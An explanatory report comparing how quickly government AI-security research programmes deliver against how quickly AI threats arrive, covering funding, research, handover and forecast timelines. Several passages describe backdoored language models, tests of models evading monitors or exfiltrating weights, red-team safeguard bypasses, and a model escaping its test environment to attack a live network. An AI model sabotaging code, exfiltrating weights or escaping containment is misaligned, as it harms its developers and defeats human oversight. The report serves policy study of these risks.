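# Can government AI-security research deliver before the threats it targets arrive?

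## The question and the programmes that face it

Governments fund research into securing AI systems and protecting people from attacks that use AI. This research usually takes years, but AI can change a great deal in months, which raises the question of whether the protection will be ready before the threat.

TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, shows how a threat can change before the research aimed at it is finished. IARPA wanted software that could inspect a finished AI model and estimate the chance that somebody had planted a backdoor (or "Trojan") in it, meaning hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger in the input activates. The draft plan covered image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, and allowed about 24 months, according to Nextgov's *IARPA Is Trying Keep Adversaries From Corrupting AI Tools* (2018). IARPA's final report is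 dated January 2026. By then the models of most concern were large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, and Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* that such models make the traditional detection methods obsolete. IARPA held its first briefing for would-be applicants on 26 February 2019, according to its *TrojAI* page, the same month that OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early large language model.

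This is target drift, a change in the technology or the threat during a programme that makes its original problem less relevant. Many organisations still use image classifiers, and IARPA widened the tests to language models before the programme closed, so the drift doesn't mean that IARPA wasted the money.

### Two kinds of protection

Some of the research secures AI systems themselves. An attacker may plant a backdoor, get a chatbot to bypass its safeguards, or steal the model, and a system may also behave dangerously with no attacker involved. Other research protects everybody else from people who use AI to cause harm, such as a criminal who has a model search a hospital's network for flaws. Defences against this kind of misuse could include patched software or a faster way to spot an outbreak, and may not involve an AI model.

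Recent British spending leans towards protecting society. *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the UK technology trade association techUK, puts AI security funding in the autumn 2026 Budget at more than £415m. About £295m of that goes to a biosecurity initiative, a "National Cyber Shield" and a centre for software vulnerabilities. Judging by their names, all three are meant to protect the country at large.

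The distinction affects timing because different people have to act. A handful of companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and a fix that one company adopts can reach all its customers at once. Protecting hospitals or water companies requires thousands of separate organisations to make changes. Two projects that take equally long to research could therefore start protecting people years apart.

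The AI Security Institute, Britain's government research body for advanced AI, works on alignment, which its *About* page lists alongside cyber misuse and control. Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what their makers intend. It may seem out of place in a security budget because it doesn't involve an outside attacker. Control is a related field that studies how to oversee a system that may be somewhat misaligned.

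Two tests in the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* show why a model's own misbehaviour is a security problem. One checks whether a model can insert vulnerabilities into its developer's code without human monitors noticing. The other checks whether it can smuggle out a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) while appearing to do a legitimate job. A hacker or a disloyal employee would do the same things, and the damage is the same whether the idea came from a person or from the model.

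Reese and colleagues, working on TrojAI, found that models nobody had tampered with often learn false shortcuts from their training data, and that an attacker could potentially exploit these much like a planted trigger. Anyone deciding whether to deploy such a model needs to find the bad behaviour whether or not someone planted it.

The timing question also applies to alignment, since methods for keeping a system in check are most useful if they exist before the system is capable enough to need them. But it is harder to tell when an alignment threat has arrived, because a model that quietly works against its developer may not produce an identifiable, newsworthy event the way a ransomware attack on a hospital does.

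### Who funds the work

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the US military. The government created it in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, and its stated mission is to create and prevent technological surprise. It pays teams in universities and industry mainly through multi-year programmes, but also offers prizes of up to $10m and small exploratory awards. Its 2026 budget is $4.322bn and the president has requested $5.039bn for 2027, but these sums cover everything the agency does, from biology to weapons. A general call from DARPA's Defense Sciences Office excludes research that would mainly bring evolutionary improvements to current practice. That rule is sensible for an agency seeking breakthroughs, but it also steers money away from the modest fixes that might be ready soonest.

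IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, does a similar job for the US intelligence agencies, and funds outside scientists through contracts, grants and prize challenges. Its programmes typically last three to five years, according to IARPA's 2013 page *Organization* and an old set of its overview slides. ODNI, the office that oversees IARPA, says on its page *Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity* that the agency can also respond quickly to new priorities. Both claims may well be true, since an agency can start a programme quickly and still wait years for its results.

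Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has the longest horizon of these bodies, aiming for transformative impact on a "decadal timeline". The government allocated it at least £1bn in June 2025. It finds most of its teams through open competition and pays them through grants or contracts. In ARIA's *Opportunity spaces*, chief executive Kathleen Fisher, who earlier led DARPA's Information Innovation Office, counts 15 programmes and more than 200 funded teams. Most of this work is unrelated to AI security, but one early research area was "Mathematics for safe AI", according to ITPro's *What is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)?* ITPro also describes seed grants of up to £500,000 for single teams with untried ideas.

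The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, does much of its research in-house. It has more than 100 technical staff, a budget of £66m a year and access to leading models before their release. It also funds outside researchers through a grant pot of more than £15m. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) reported that AISI released its findings on Mythos, a model Anthropic held back over fears about its hacking ability, only six days after the company announced it. Even so, Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, told the newspaper that the speed of the technology relative to governments keeps her up at night.

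The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. It tests models and works with companies on standards. The New York Times put CAISI's 2026 funding at about US$10m. AISI's £66m is roughly US$88m at the exchange rate the newspaper used.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds basic research across most of science, largely in universities. Scientists propose projects, panels of other scientists review them, and the winners receive grants that usually run for several years. Work on AI safety and computer security competes with many other subjects for this money.

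### From a call to a working tool

Research of this kind usually begins with a call for proposals, a public document in which the funder describes a problem and invites teams to bid for the work. US agencies often use a form called a Broad Agency Announcement. The U.S. Army Research Office issued its *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019) jointly with IARPA on 2 May 2019. Teams had until 31 May to send a short concept paper. The agencies planned to pick the best of these by 10 June, and the chosen teams then had until 25 July to write a full proposal. The agencies scheduled the final selection for 1 September, four months after the call, and the programme started in 2020.

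An award is the agreement under which a winning team gets its money. It may be a grant, which supports research, or a contract, which buys more closely specified work. ARIA, for instance, gives companies grants for basic research and contracts for work on more mature technology. It gives universities grants for both.

Funders commonly split a programme into phases, each with its own goals. The end of a phase is a natural decision point, when the funder may continue, change or stop a line of work. TrojAI had a base year and one option year, so IARPA could have ended it after twelve months. The call also planned stages of rising difficulty. The teams' software would first have 24 hours to check 100 AI models, and later probably 1,000 in the same time. A separate testing team would run the software on models that the researchers had never seen, which is a decent guard against detectors that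 work only on their makers' own examples. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme with a second phase, turning the planned two-year effort into a long-horizon programme, one that runs for several years before its main results are due.

A programme manager runs each programme. IARPA's *Our Program Managers* describes someone who comes up with the idea, sets the goals and tests, and manages the research from start to finish. ARIA calls the same role Programme Director, and Fisher, in *Become an ARIA Programme Director*, promises recruits the autonomy to set a programme's direction and steer its portfolio. Each programme therefore depends heavily on one person's judgement about where the technology is going.

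Finding that person takes time too. ARIA opened applications in August 2026 for its third group of directors, who are due to start in May 2027. Until this year, new directors also spent their first months defining a broad research area before they could build a programme within it. ARIA has now set seven such areas in advance, partly so that the next group can start working on programmes on their first day.

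Transition is the handover of a research result to an organisation that will use and maintain it. IARPA needs this step because it has no operational role and doesn't deploy technology itself; according to its *About Us* page, it helps intelligence agencies take up the results. DARPA's programmes likewise aim at proof of concept and leave implementation to partners. A detector that scores well in tests protects nobody until someone runs it on models before deploying them. Kristopher Reese, TrojAI's programme manager, told AFCEA, a US defence-technology association, that he hoped the work would lead to a commercial antivirus for AI models. He said some of the teams might spin off, but he couldn't say whether they would.

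Funders want an actionable result, meaning a finding, tool or standard that a named user can apply now to reduce a threat. Some of AISI's testing produces one with hardly any transition. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that AISI's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The team passes such findings to the companies, which then try to fix the problem. The companies are obvious users and already have a reason to act, whereas it was less obvious who would use TrojAI's detectors.

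### Comparing two dates

Lead time is the time from the decision to fund research to when its result protects a real system. Threat arrival is the date when a threat reaches a specified stage. The stage must be specified because the first laboratory demonstration can come years before the first real attack. The timing gap is the lead time minus the time left until threat arrival. If the gap is positive, the protection comes late.

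Suppose a funder commits today to a four-year project against a threat whose first real attack it expects in three years. If the result starts protecting people on the day the project ends, the timing gap is 4 − 3 = 1 year, and defenders go without the protection for that year. A project's length is rarely the whole lead time, though. Add six months for the call and selection and six more for transition, and the lead time is five years and the gap two. The three years is only a forecast, too. If the first attack takes six years to come, the same five-year effort finishes with a year to spare. (A late result may still be worth paying for, since attackers don't stop after the first attack.)

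The AI Security Institute compared the cyber skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. A company can restrict a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. A funder who sees a worrying cyber skill in a closed model today should probably plan for open models to match it within a year, well before a new three-year programme would finish.

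AI models are already highly skilled at hacking. The New York Times reported in May that in AISI's tests, models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than the 20 hours a skilled human hacker would usually need.

Some threats change more slowly. Researchers had described backdoors in image classifiers before TrojAI began, and Reese and colleagues still treat backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem in 2026. A slow project on such a threat may well finish while the threat still exists, but its methods could suit a kind of model that fewer people worry about by then.

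## How long research takes to become usable protection

Researchers can publish a way to defend an AI model years before anyone uses it in practice, so whether a programme delivered before its threat arrived depends on what counts as the result. The result could be a published finding that a method works or fails, a tool that people outside the original team can run, or a protection running on a system that somebody might attack. Lead time ends only when a protection is in use, but a headline about a successful programme could refer to any of the three.

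GARD, a DARPA programme to protect AI from deceptive inputs, produced its tools early but may have been late to provide protection. An attacker might, for instance, put a sticker on a tank so that image-recognition software classifies it as a school bus. DARPA's web page *GARD* lists a testbed, a toolbox for defending models and a set of test images, all open to other researchers. By March 2024 DARPA had given some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes AI across the US military, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, said the tools could then be customised for military needs, so they presumably needed more work before they protected anything.

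The threat could be dated from when soldiers began to rely on weapons whose AI an enemy could deceive. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) introduces a later DARPA programme that tests military AI by attacking it, and cites a July 2024 news report on AI weapons in Ukraine. If the threat dates from that month, GARD's tools were ready about three months before it. But neither DefenseScoop nor Bastian names a weapon that ran GARD's defences by then. If none did, GARD was not yet protecting any weapons when the threat arrived.

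The answer changes if the deadline is a later stage of the threat, such as the first real attack. Bastian also wrote in March 2025 that nobody had demonstrated such attacks in operational settings. A defence the military adopted after that date could therefore still have come before the first real attack.

### Getting money to a research team

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. According to its report *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026), a defence technology project can wait almost two years for its money after entering the budget process as a proposal. Defence officials complained that planning so far ahead can hinder innovation, though the process also gives Congress the information it needs for oversight. If the lead time is counted from when Congress approves the money, it excludes most of this wait. The threat keeps developing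 during the wait, so a funder who counts from approval will underestimate how long the whole effort takes.

An agency that already has funding can start sooner, but it still has to design the programme and find teams. IARPA had a draft plan for TrojAI in 2018, but the programme did not begin until 2020, at least four months after the date set for choosing teams. Contract negotiations may explain some of the delay after that date.

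The AI Security Institute (AISI) planned a quicker process for its Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers. Under the timetable in AISI's *How to apply*, applications opened on 30 July 2025, expressions of interest were due by 10 September, and applicants would hear back a week later. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to write a full proposal with help from an assigned adviser, and AISI aimed to decide between 5 and 19 November. Winners had only a week to sign the funding agreement because it is standard and AISI doesn't negotiate it. On this schedule, a project could begin a little over four months after applications opened.

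ARIA allowed nearly six months for a much bigger award. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) invited bids for a single £18m grant to run the machine-learning research in its programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees. Applicants had 14 weeks to prepare applications of up to 50 pages. The winner had to be a British non-profit with world-class cybersecurity, a board devoted to the public interest, and at least £3.6m in conditional commitments from other funders. ARIA planned to name the winner on 17 November (the same call elsewhere says December) and to sign within four weeks. It could have moved faster by asking for less, but it was worried about the harm a badly run host organisation might do with the technology.

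Even a programme designed for speed can be slow to award contracts. The US defence department's Rapid Innovation Program took about 18 months to invite proposals, choose among them and award contracts, according to GAO's *DOD Rapid Innovation Program* (2015). Between fiscal years 2011 and 2015 it received more than 11,000 short papers for about 435 projects, so reviewers had roughly 25 papers to read for every award.

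Funders control most of these delays. They can ask for shorter applications, set contract terms in advance or hire more reviewers. DARPA's small-business scheme normally starts with a feasibility study of about six months, but a company can skip it by showing its idea is already feasible, according to DARPA's *I2O Office Wide Proposers Day* (2024).

### Doing and testing the research

The research itself is usually the longest step a funder can plan for. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) gives three to five years as DARPA's typical timeframe. SABER has a shorter schedule of 24 months and starts with existing AI systems.

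Some delay comes from the difficulty of the problem, and a funder can do little about that except back several approaches at once. Other delays come from outside the research program. Reese and colleagues write that TrojAI could begin work on large language models only after Meta released its LLaMA models in February 2023, because they were among the first that researchers could download and examine. Even with perfect planning, IARPA would have had to wait for Meta, though a funder with better access to companies' models might have started earlier.

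Teams also have to wait for each other's work. In ARIA's June 2025 plan for Safeguarded AI, one group would deliver the full specification of a mathematical language in September 2026. Two other groups would then build software for it by August or September 2027, and application teams would deliver products or pilot deployments by the end of that year. If the specification came three months late and nobody made up the time, the software would arrive just as the final products were due.

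Independent testing adds to the lead time if it starts after the research ends. SABER avoids this by testing throughout two nine-month exercises, one on a self-driving ground vehicle and one on a drone, with experiments at the end of months one, three, six and nine of each. In a separate review of how the US military tests weapons, GAO also called for testers to help plan purchases, repeated rounds of tests and continuing advice from users. The funder decides when testing happens, so this delay is easier to avoid than a scientific setback. However, testers still need something realistic to test on. SABER depends on other teams for its vehicles and drones, and a late delivery could hold up a whole exercise.

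### Handing over the result

A finished tool needs an organisation to adopt it. Turek called the CDAO a "natural transition partner" for DARPA, but the Pentagon formed that office only in 2022. An AI security programme that ended before then would have needed another recipient.

The recipient also needs money. Officials told GAO of several cases in which military commands asked for a technology that was ready, but a military department had not budgeted for it. A tool that misses one budget may be delayed by up to two more years. The defence department has a special fund that helps small companies start producing and delivering finished products during this wait for regular funding.

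Many research results, such as DARPA's proofs of concept, aren't ready for buyers. Defense One's *GAO* (2015) reports that some potentially viable DARPA technologies go unused because they may not be mature enough for the officials who buy equipment. Someone has to fund the work of developing them further, which may interest neither the researchers nor the buyers.

A funder can prepare for the handover while the research is still running. Many officials told GAO for a 2013 audit that written transition agreements help hold everyone to their commitments. DARPA also has a scheme that places an entrepreneur in a research team for at least a year to help bring the team's technology to market. DARPA's Information Innovation Office, which ran GARD, wants to work with the companies that build large AI models, partly to pass new techniques on to them.

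The funder has the least control over adoption. A company might add a safeguard to its chatbot in the next update, but a defence built into a weapon has to fit the weapon's schedule. The Pentagon takes almost 12 years on average to deliver the first version of a weapon system, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisition Reform* (2025). That average covers whole weapons and would badly overstate the wait for software that runs on existing computers.

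A faster purchasing route doesn't help much if the research isn't finished. Congress created a route that should deliver within five years, but 18 of 40 programmes entered it between 2018 and 2025 with immature technologies, according to Inkstick, which quotes GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026).

### The dates of six programmes

The table compares GARD, TrojAI, SABER, Safeguarded AI, the Alignment Project and the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA's competition for AI that finds and repairs software flaws. A dash marks a missing date, though one may have been published.

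| Programme | Announcement | Deadline for proposals | First award | Planned end | First recorded transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARD (DARPA) | — | — | — | Fiscal year 2024 | By March 2024 (some tools to the CDAO) |
| TrojAI (IARPA) | 26 February 2019 | 25 July 2019 | Selection planned for 1 September 2019; programme began in 2020 | About two years after the start; extended in 2022 | — |
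| SABER (DARPA) | 12 March 2025 (briefing for applicants) | — | — | 24 months after the start | — |
| Safeguarded AI (ARIA), £18m grant only | 25 June 2025 | 1 October 2025 | Selection planned for 17 November 2025 | End of 2027 | — |
| AI Cyber Challenge (DARPA) | Before November 2024 | — | — | — | — |
| Alignment Project (AISI), first round | 30 July 2025 | 10 September 2025 (expressions of interest) | Decisions planned for 5–19 November 2025 | — | — |

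Most of the award dates are planned dates, and TrojAI started late, so the others may have slipped too. The date given for GARD's transition is when Turek spoke about it publicly, so the handover may have happened earlier.

TrojAI planned for about six months between the first briefing and the choice of teams. The equivalent period for the Alignment Project was about three and a half months. Saving two or three months is worthwhile when AI changes this quickly, but SABER's research alone takes 24 months, so a funder who wants protection much sooner also has to shorten the research or the handover.

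### How often defence research reaches users

GAO could not reliably determine how often DARPA's research reaches users. Its 2015 review covered 150 programmes that DARPA had successfully completed between fiscal years 2010 and 2014, but DARPA had defined and assessed transition to users too inconsistently for the auditors to report a rate for the whole group. They instead studied documents from a random sample of ten programmes to identify what had helped transition.

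GAO identified four factors that contributed to success. The most important were demand from the military or industry, and a link to a research area in which DARPA had a lasting interest. Both were generally visible when a programme began, so a funder could check for them before spending money. Ten cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the sample excluded programmes that DARPA had abandoned.

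The auditors partly blamed management. DARPA treated transition as a secondary priority and left it to programme managers, who received little training in it. Senior staff reviewed the programmes periodically but didn't regularly check whether the transition plans still made sense. DARPA also stayed out of most of the defence department's transition schemes, saying their requirements were hard to meet within three to five years.

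GAO recommended regular checks on transition plans, more training and wider sharing of technical data. The Defense Department replied that DARPA's director already discussed transition throughout a programme and that tailored training better suited managers who stay only a short time. After DARPA said in June 2018 that it planned no further action, GAO closed all three recommendations as not implemented.

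Measured transition rates are fairly high for programmes that begin with more mature technology. GAO found that half of the 44 completed Rapid Innovation Program projects it examined had reached a weapons programme or another user. A committed military user and mature technology at the start could improve the odds of transition. In the 2013 audit, programmes across the department reported to GAO an average transition rate of over 70%, and most of them targeted fairly mature technologies.

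More recent figures fall in a similar range. The Defense Innovation Unit, which adapts commercial technology for the military, made 450 prototype awards between fiscal years 2016 and 2023. It reported that 51% of its completed prototypes went into production, according to GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025). The defence department's central research office claims that 42 of 50 projects in its own prototyping schemes transitioned in fiscal year 2023 (84%) and 11 of 14 in 2024 (79%).

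The research office's figures depend heavily on how it defines transition and failure. The office counts a prototype as a transition if it moves to an established military programme, and as a failure if it misses its technical goals or doesn't inform such a programme. A prototype that met its goals and informed a programme, but went no further, is neither. Even a transition doesn't show that anyone used the technology in the field.

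The department is trying to improve its records. In 2022 it broadened its definition of transition to include transfers to industry and other agencies, and in 2024 it formally set up a group to track them. That work was still under way in August 2025. One official estimated that the research office's data captured only 70 to 80% of the military departments' current technology projects. In September 2025, *GAO Says DOD Lacks Crucial Info On Prototype Deals* (Lyskawa, 2025) reported that GAO had also found that the department doesn't track whether its special prototype deals lead to standard production contracts.

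None of these rates measures early research into AI security. TrojAI and GARD began with unsolved scientific problems, much further from a product than most of the prototypes that GAO counted. A funder planning similar research should probably expect less than half of it to reach a real system, and should assume that any forecast lead time applies only if the handover succeeds.

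## When a threat counts as having arrived

A threat arrives in four stages. It is *shown in a laboratory* when researchers get it to work under controlled conditions. It is *possible for a well-resourced attacker* when a state agency or a rich criminal group could use it on a real target, whether or not any has. It is *seen in a real attack* when somebody uses it on a victim, and it is *common* when ordinary organisations should expect to face it.

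AI-enabled cyberattacks have gone through all four stages, and the dates are years apart, partly because the term covers so much. It can mean a criminal using a chatbot to tidy up a scam email, or a model breaking into a company's network without human help.

### Dating AI-enabled cyberattacks

The scam emails came first. By January 2024 attackers of every type, from state hackers to novices, were already using AI to some degree, according to NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. (The NCSC, or National Cyber Security Centre, is the British government's cyber defence agency.)

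AI that carries out most of a break-in took longer. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported the first large spying campaign conducted almost entirely by AI, according to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). Booz Allen is a consultancy with a commercial interest in the subject, and the original claim is Anthropic's own. If the claim is right, the stage before, when a well-resourced attacker is able to do this, was reached by autumn 2025 at the latest. Outsiders can rarely date that stage any other way, because a state that acquires a new way of hacking has strong reasons to keep it secret.

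The laboratory result came about half a year after the real attack. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company, as Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports. The test was harder than a real intrusion in one respect, because the model had to get through the whole chain alone. In real intrusions people can step in at the critical decisions, as Booz Allen describes, so attackers can use a helpful but unreliable tool before it can pass the institute's test. A funder who waits for the first full laboratory demonstration may therefore be warned only after real attacks have begun.

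In July 2026, a model escaped from its test environment, found new vulnerabilities and broke into another company's live network, with no criminal or spy directing it. Booz Allen counts this as a complete real-world attack by an AI. The intrusion was real, but it is little evidence of what human attackers could do at the time.

Attacks run largely by AI became common, or close to it, in the autumn of 2026. On 13 November the FBI issued an alert about an open-source framework that lets a language model run conventional hacking tools. Attackers had used it against finance, government, energy, healthcare and other sectors, and some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to The Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At "Machine Speed"* (2026). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had by then responded to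 "numerous incidents" involving such frameworks in federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure, according to its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (IBTimes UK, *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*).

Whether a threat is "common" is still a judgement call. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* notes that CISA didn't say how many incidents it had seen. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security firm Infrawatch has tracked 10,848 services running these frameworks. But some of them may be harmless, because the frameworks began as legitimate products for testing a network's security.

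The attacks that have become common are also fairly unsophisticated. They exploit default passwords, leaked credentials and badly configured systems. CISA found that the frameworks mainly add speed and scale, without changing attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they target.

It can be hard to tell whether an attack belongs on the timeline of AI threats, because speed is the main sign that AI was involved. After an attack on a large British government department in November 2026, the prime minister told a parliamentary committee that it was AI-enabled. His office would say only that the attack's speed and nature suggested this, according to Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*. Neither the prime minister nor his office explained whether AI had helped human hackers or had run the attack.

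A model that breaks into a well-defended network unaided is a more serious threat, but so far the evidence for it comes mostly from the laboratory. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that the two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

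AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Nobody was defending the network, some of the usual Windows protections were off, and a configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems from the start. AISI acknowledges, in a passage quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, that a real attacker would have to get that first access and then avoid or outrun any security team that was watching. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably breach any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, Help Net Security reports. Whether a well-resourced attacker could already do this therefore depends on whose network it targets.

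| Version of the threat | Shown in a laboratory | Possible for a well-resourced attacker | Seen in a real attack | Common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps people with scams and research | — | By January 2024 | By January 2024 | Arguably by January 2024 |
| AI carries out most of an intrusion | April 2026 (whole attack, unaided) | By autumn 2025 | Autumn 2025 | About November 2026 |
| AI breaks into a hardened network unaided | Announced December 2026 | Depends on the target | — | — |

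The same programme can look badly late, nearly on time or early, depending on the choice of row and column. Suppose a funder had started work in January 2024 on a defence with a lead time of 36 months. The first real attack run mostly by AI came about 21 months later (taking autumn 2025 to mean October), so the timing gap is 36 − 21 = 15 months. Such attacks became common after about 34 months, which gives a gap of two months. If the defence also works against a model that can break into hardened networks unaided, it might arrive before attacks of that kind are common.

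### How the official forecasts did

A funder deciding today has to use forecasts, and the NCSC has published two that are now old enough to check. The first, published on 24 January 2024, covered the following two years. The NCSC expected AI to increase the number and impact of attacks, mostly by improving methods attackers already used. It thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025 and were highly likely to remain limited to attackers with good training data, expertise and money.

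That prediction held up reasonably well. The campaign Anthropic reported came in autumn 2025, after the period in which the NCSC had thought such a campaign unlikely. The forecast looks weaker on the details. The NCSC estimated how much AI would help different attackers with each step of an attack. For "lateral movement" (moving between computers inside a network), it expected minimal help for states and organised criminals and none for novices. If AI really did conduct almost all of a large campaign before the forecast's two years were up, it probably gave the attackers more than minimal help with the later steps.

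The NCSC assumed there would be no significant breakthrough towards "transformative" AI, and told readers to keep that assumption under review. Stating the assumption was honest, but the assumption excluded the case in which a funder would most need a warning.

The second forecast, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (7 May 2025), judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and said skilled attackers would need to stay involved. Fourteen months later, a model broke into a company's live network by itself.

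The forecast is partly defensible, because the NCSC presumably had in mind a model that an attacker had developed as a weapon, and that model was not one. On the probability scale that British intelligence analysts use, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25 to 35%, so unlikely events happen quite often. The NCSC also wrote that technical surprise was likely. Still, a busy official could easily have read "unlikely to 2027" as "not before 2027" and planned a research schedule around it.

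The NCSC predicted the kind of attacks better than their timing. It expected that AI tools would spread to a wider range of attackers, that they would mostly enhance existing techniques, and that systems without the latest security fixes would suffer more attacks. By November 2026 the FBI, CISA and the NCSC were describing a very similar pattern. A funder in 2025 could therefore have used the forecast to choose what to defend against, but would have been wise to assume that the attacks would arrive earlier than it predicted.

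A third forecast came on 3 November 2026, when the NCSC reported that AI-powered malware was highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical national infrastructure by 2028, according to IBTimes UK. *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, who heads the agency, expects AI to find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale. Even if "by 2028" means the end of that year, only about two years remain, so a typical DARPA programme of three to five years would finish too late if it started now.

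AISI has early access to leading models, so it should be better placed than almost anyone to forecast what they can do. It spent five months building the Zero Energy cybersecurity test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra came out in September and solved it. AISI had kept revising its forecasts upwards during the year, but progress was still faster than it predicted, according to the Romanian outlet CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy"*.

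The configuration mistake complicates this failure, because AISI had presumably made its prediction about the test as designed, with models starting outside the network, and the models took an easier version. AISI plans to test both starting positions, which should show how much the mistake mattered. The mistake probably doesn't explain everything, since GPT-5.6 Sol still failed.

### The shrinking doubling time

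AISI also tracks the speed of progress with a measure called a time horizon. Researchers collect hacking tasks and note how long a human expert would need for each. They then test a model on the tasks and calculate the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This means the model would probably complete four in five tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the ones in the test. The time the model itself takes may be different.

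In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

The difference between 8 and 4.7 may not sound like much. If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it has grown by a factor of

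$$2^{t/d}.$$

Over a four-year programme ($t = 48$ months), task length would grow by a factor of $2^{48/8} = 64$ with an 8-month doubling time, or $2^{48/4.7} \approx 1{,}200$ with a 4.7-month doubling time. Starting from 16 minutes, the slower trend would reach tasks that take an expert about 17 hours, and the faster one would reach tasks of more than 300 hours, or roughly eight working weeks.

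This calculation shows how sensitive a four-year plan is to a number that AISI revised within three months. It is not a forecast. Most of the funders in this comparison allow more than three months just for choosing research teams. Even the 4.7-month figure is uncertain, since leaving out any single model moves it to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Over four years, those two values give factors of about 3,300 and 780.

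The same calculation also works in reverse, from a given amount of growth to the time it takes. Suppose a threat becomes serious once the horizon has grown 64-fold, which takes six doublings. If the horizon doubles every 8 months, that takes 48 months, and a four-year research effort finishes just in time. If it doubles every 4.7 months, that takes about 28 months, and the same effort finishes about 20 months late.

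The measure has important limitations. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks are eight hours or longer, and the longest is 12 hours, so the tasks are almost too short to measure the newest models. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), which keeps the results comparable over time but understates what a model can do with more tokens. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

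The tasks also leave out much of what makes real hacking difficult. They are self-contained puzzles with no defenders, so a longer horizon doesn't translate directly into more break-ins. AISI says the trend can't show when AI will reach any particular level of danger.

Some outside evidence also supports the fast trend. AISI calculates that results from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a software task AI can complete, imply a doubling time of about 4.2 months since late 2024. Software engineering is a broader skill and METR uses different tasks, so the agreement makes it less likely that the fast trend is an accident of AISI's test. It's probably safer to plan for a doubling time of months than to base a schedule on any one estimate.

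### Deciding before the evidence is clear

The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems can gain a dangerous ability quickly, while solid evidence about the danger builds up slowly. A government that acts early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave it with no protection when the harm comes.

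Across the four stages, the evidence generally improves as a threat gets closer to being common, but the time left to prepare shrinks. If a defence takes three years to deliver, a government that started after the first real attack run mostly by AI, in late 2025, would have it in late 2028, about two years after such attacks became common. A government that waited until they were common would have it in late 2029. To be ready by November 2026, it would have had to start in November 2023, before the NCSC had published its first forecast.

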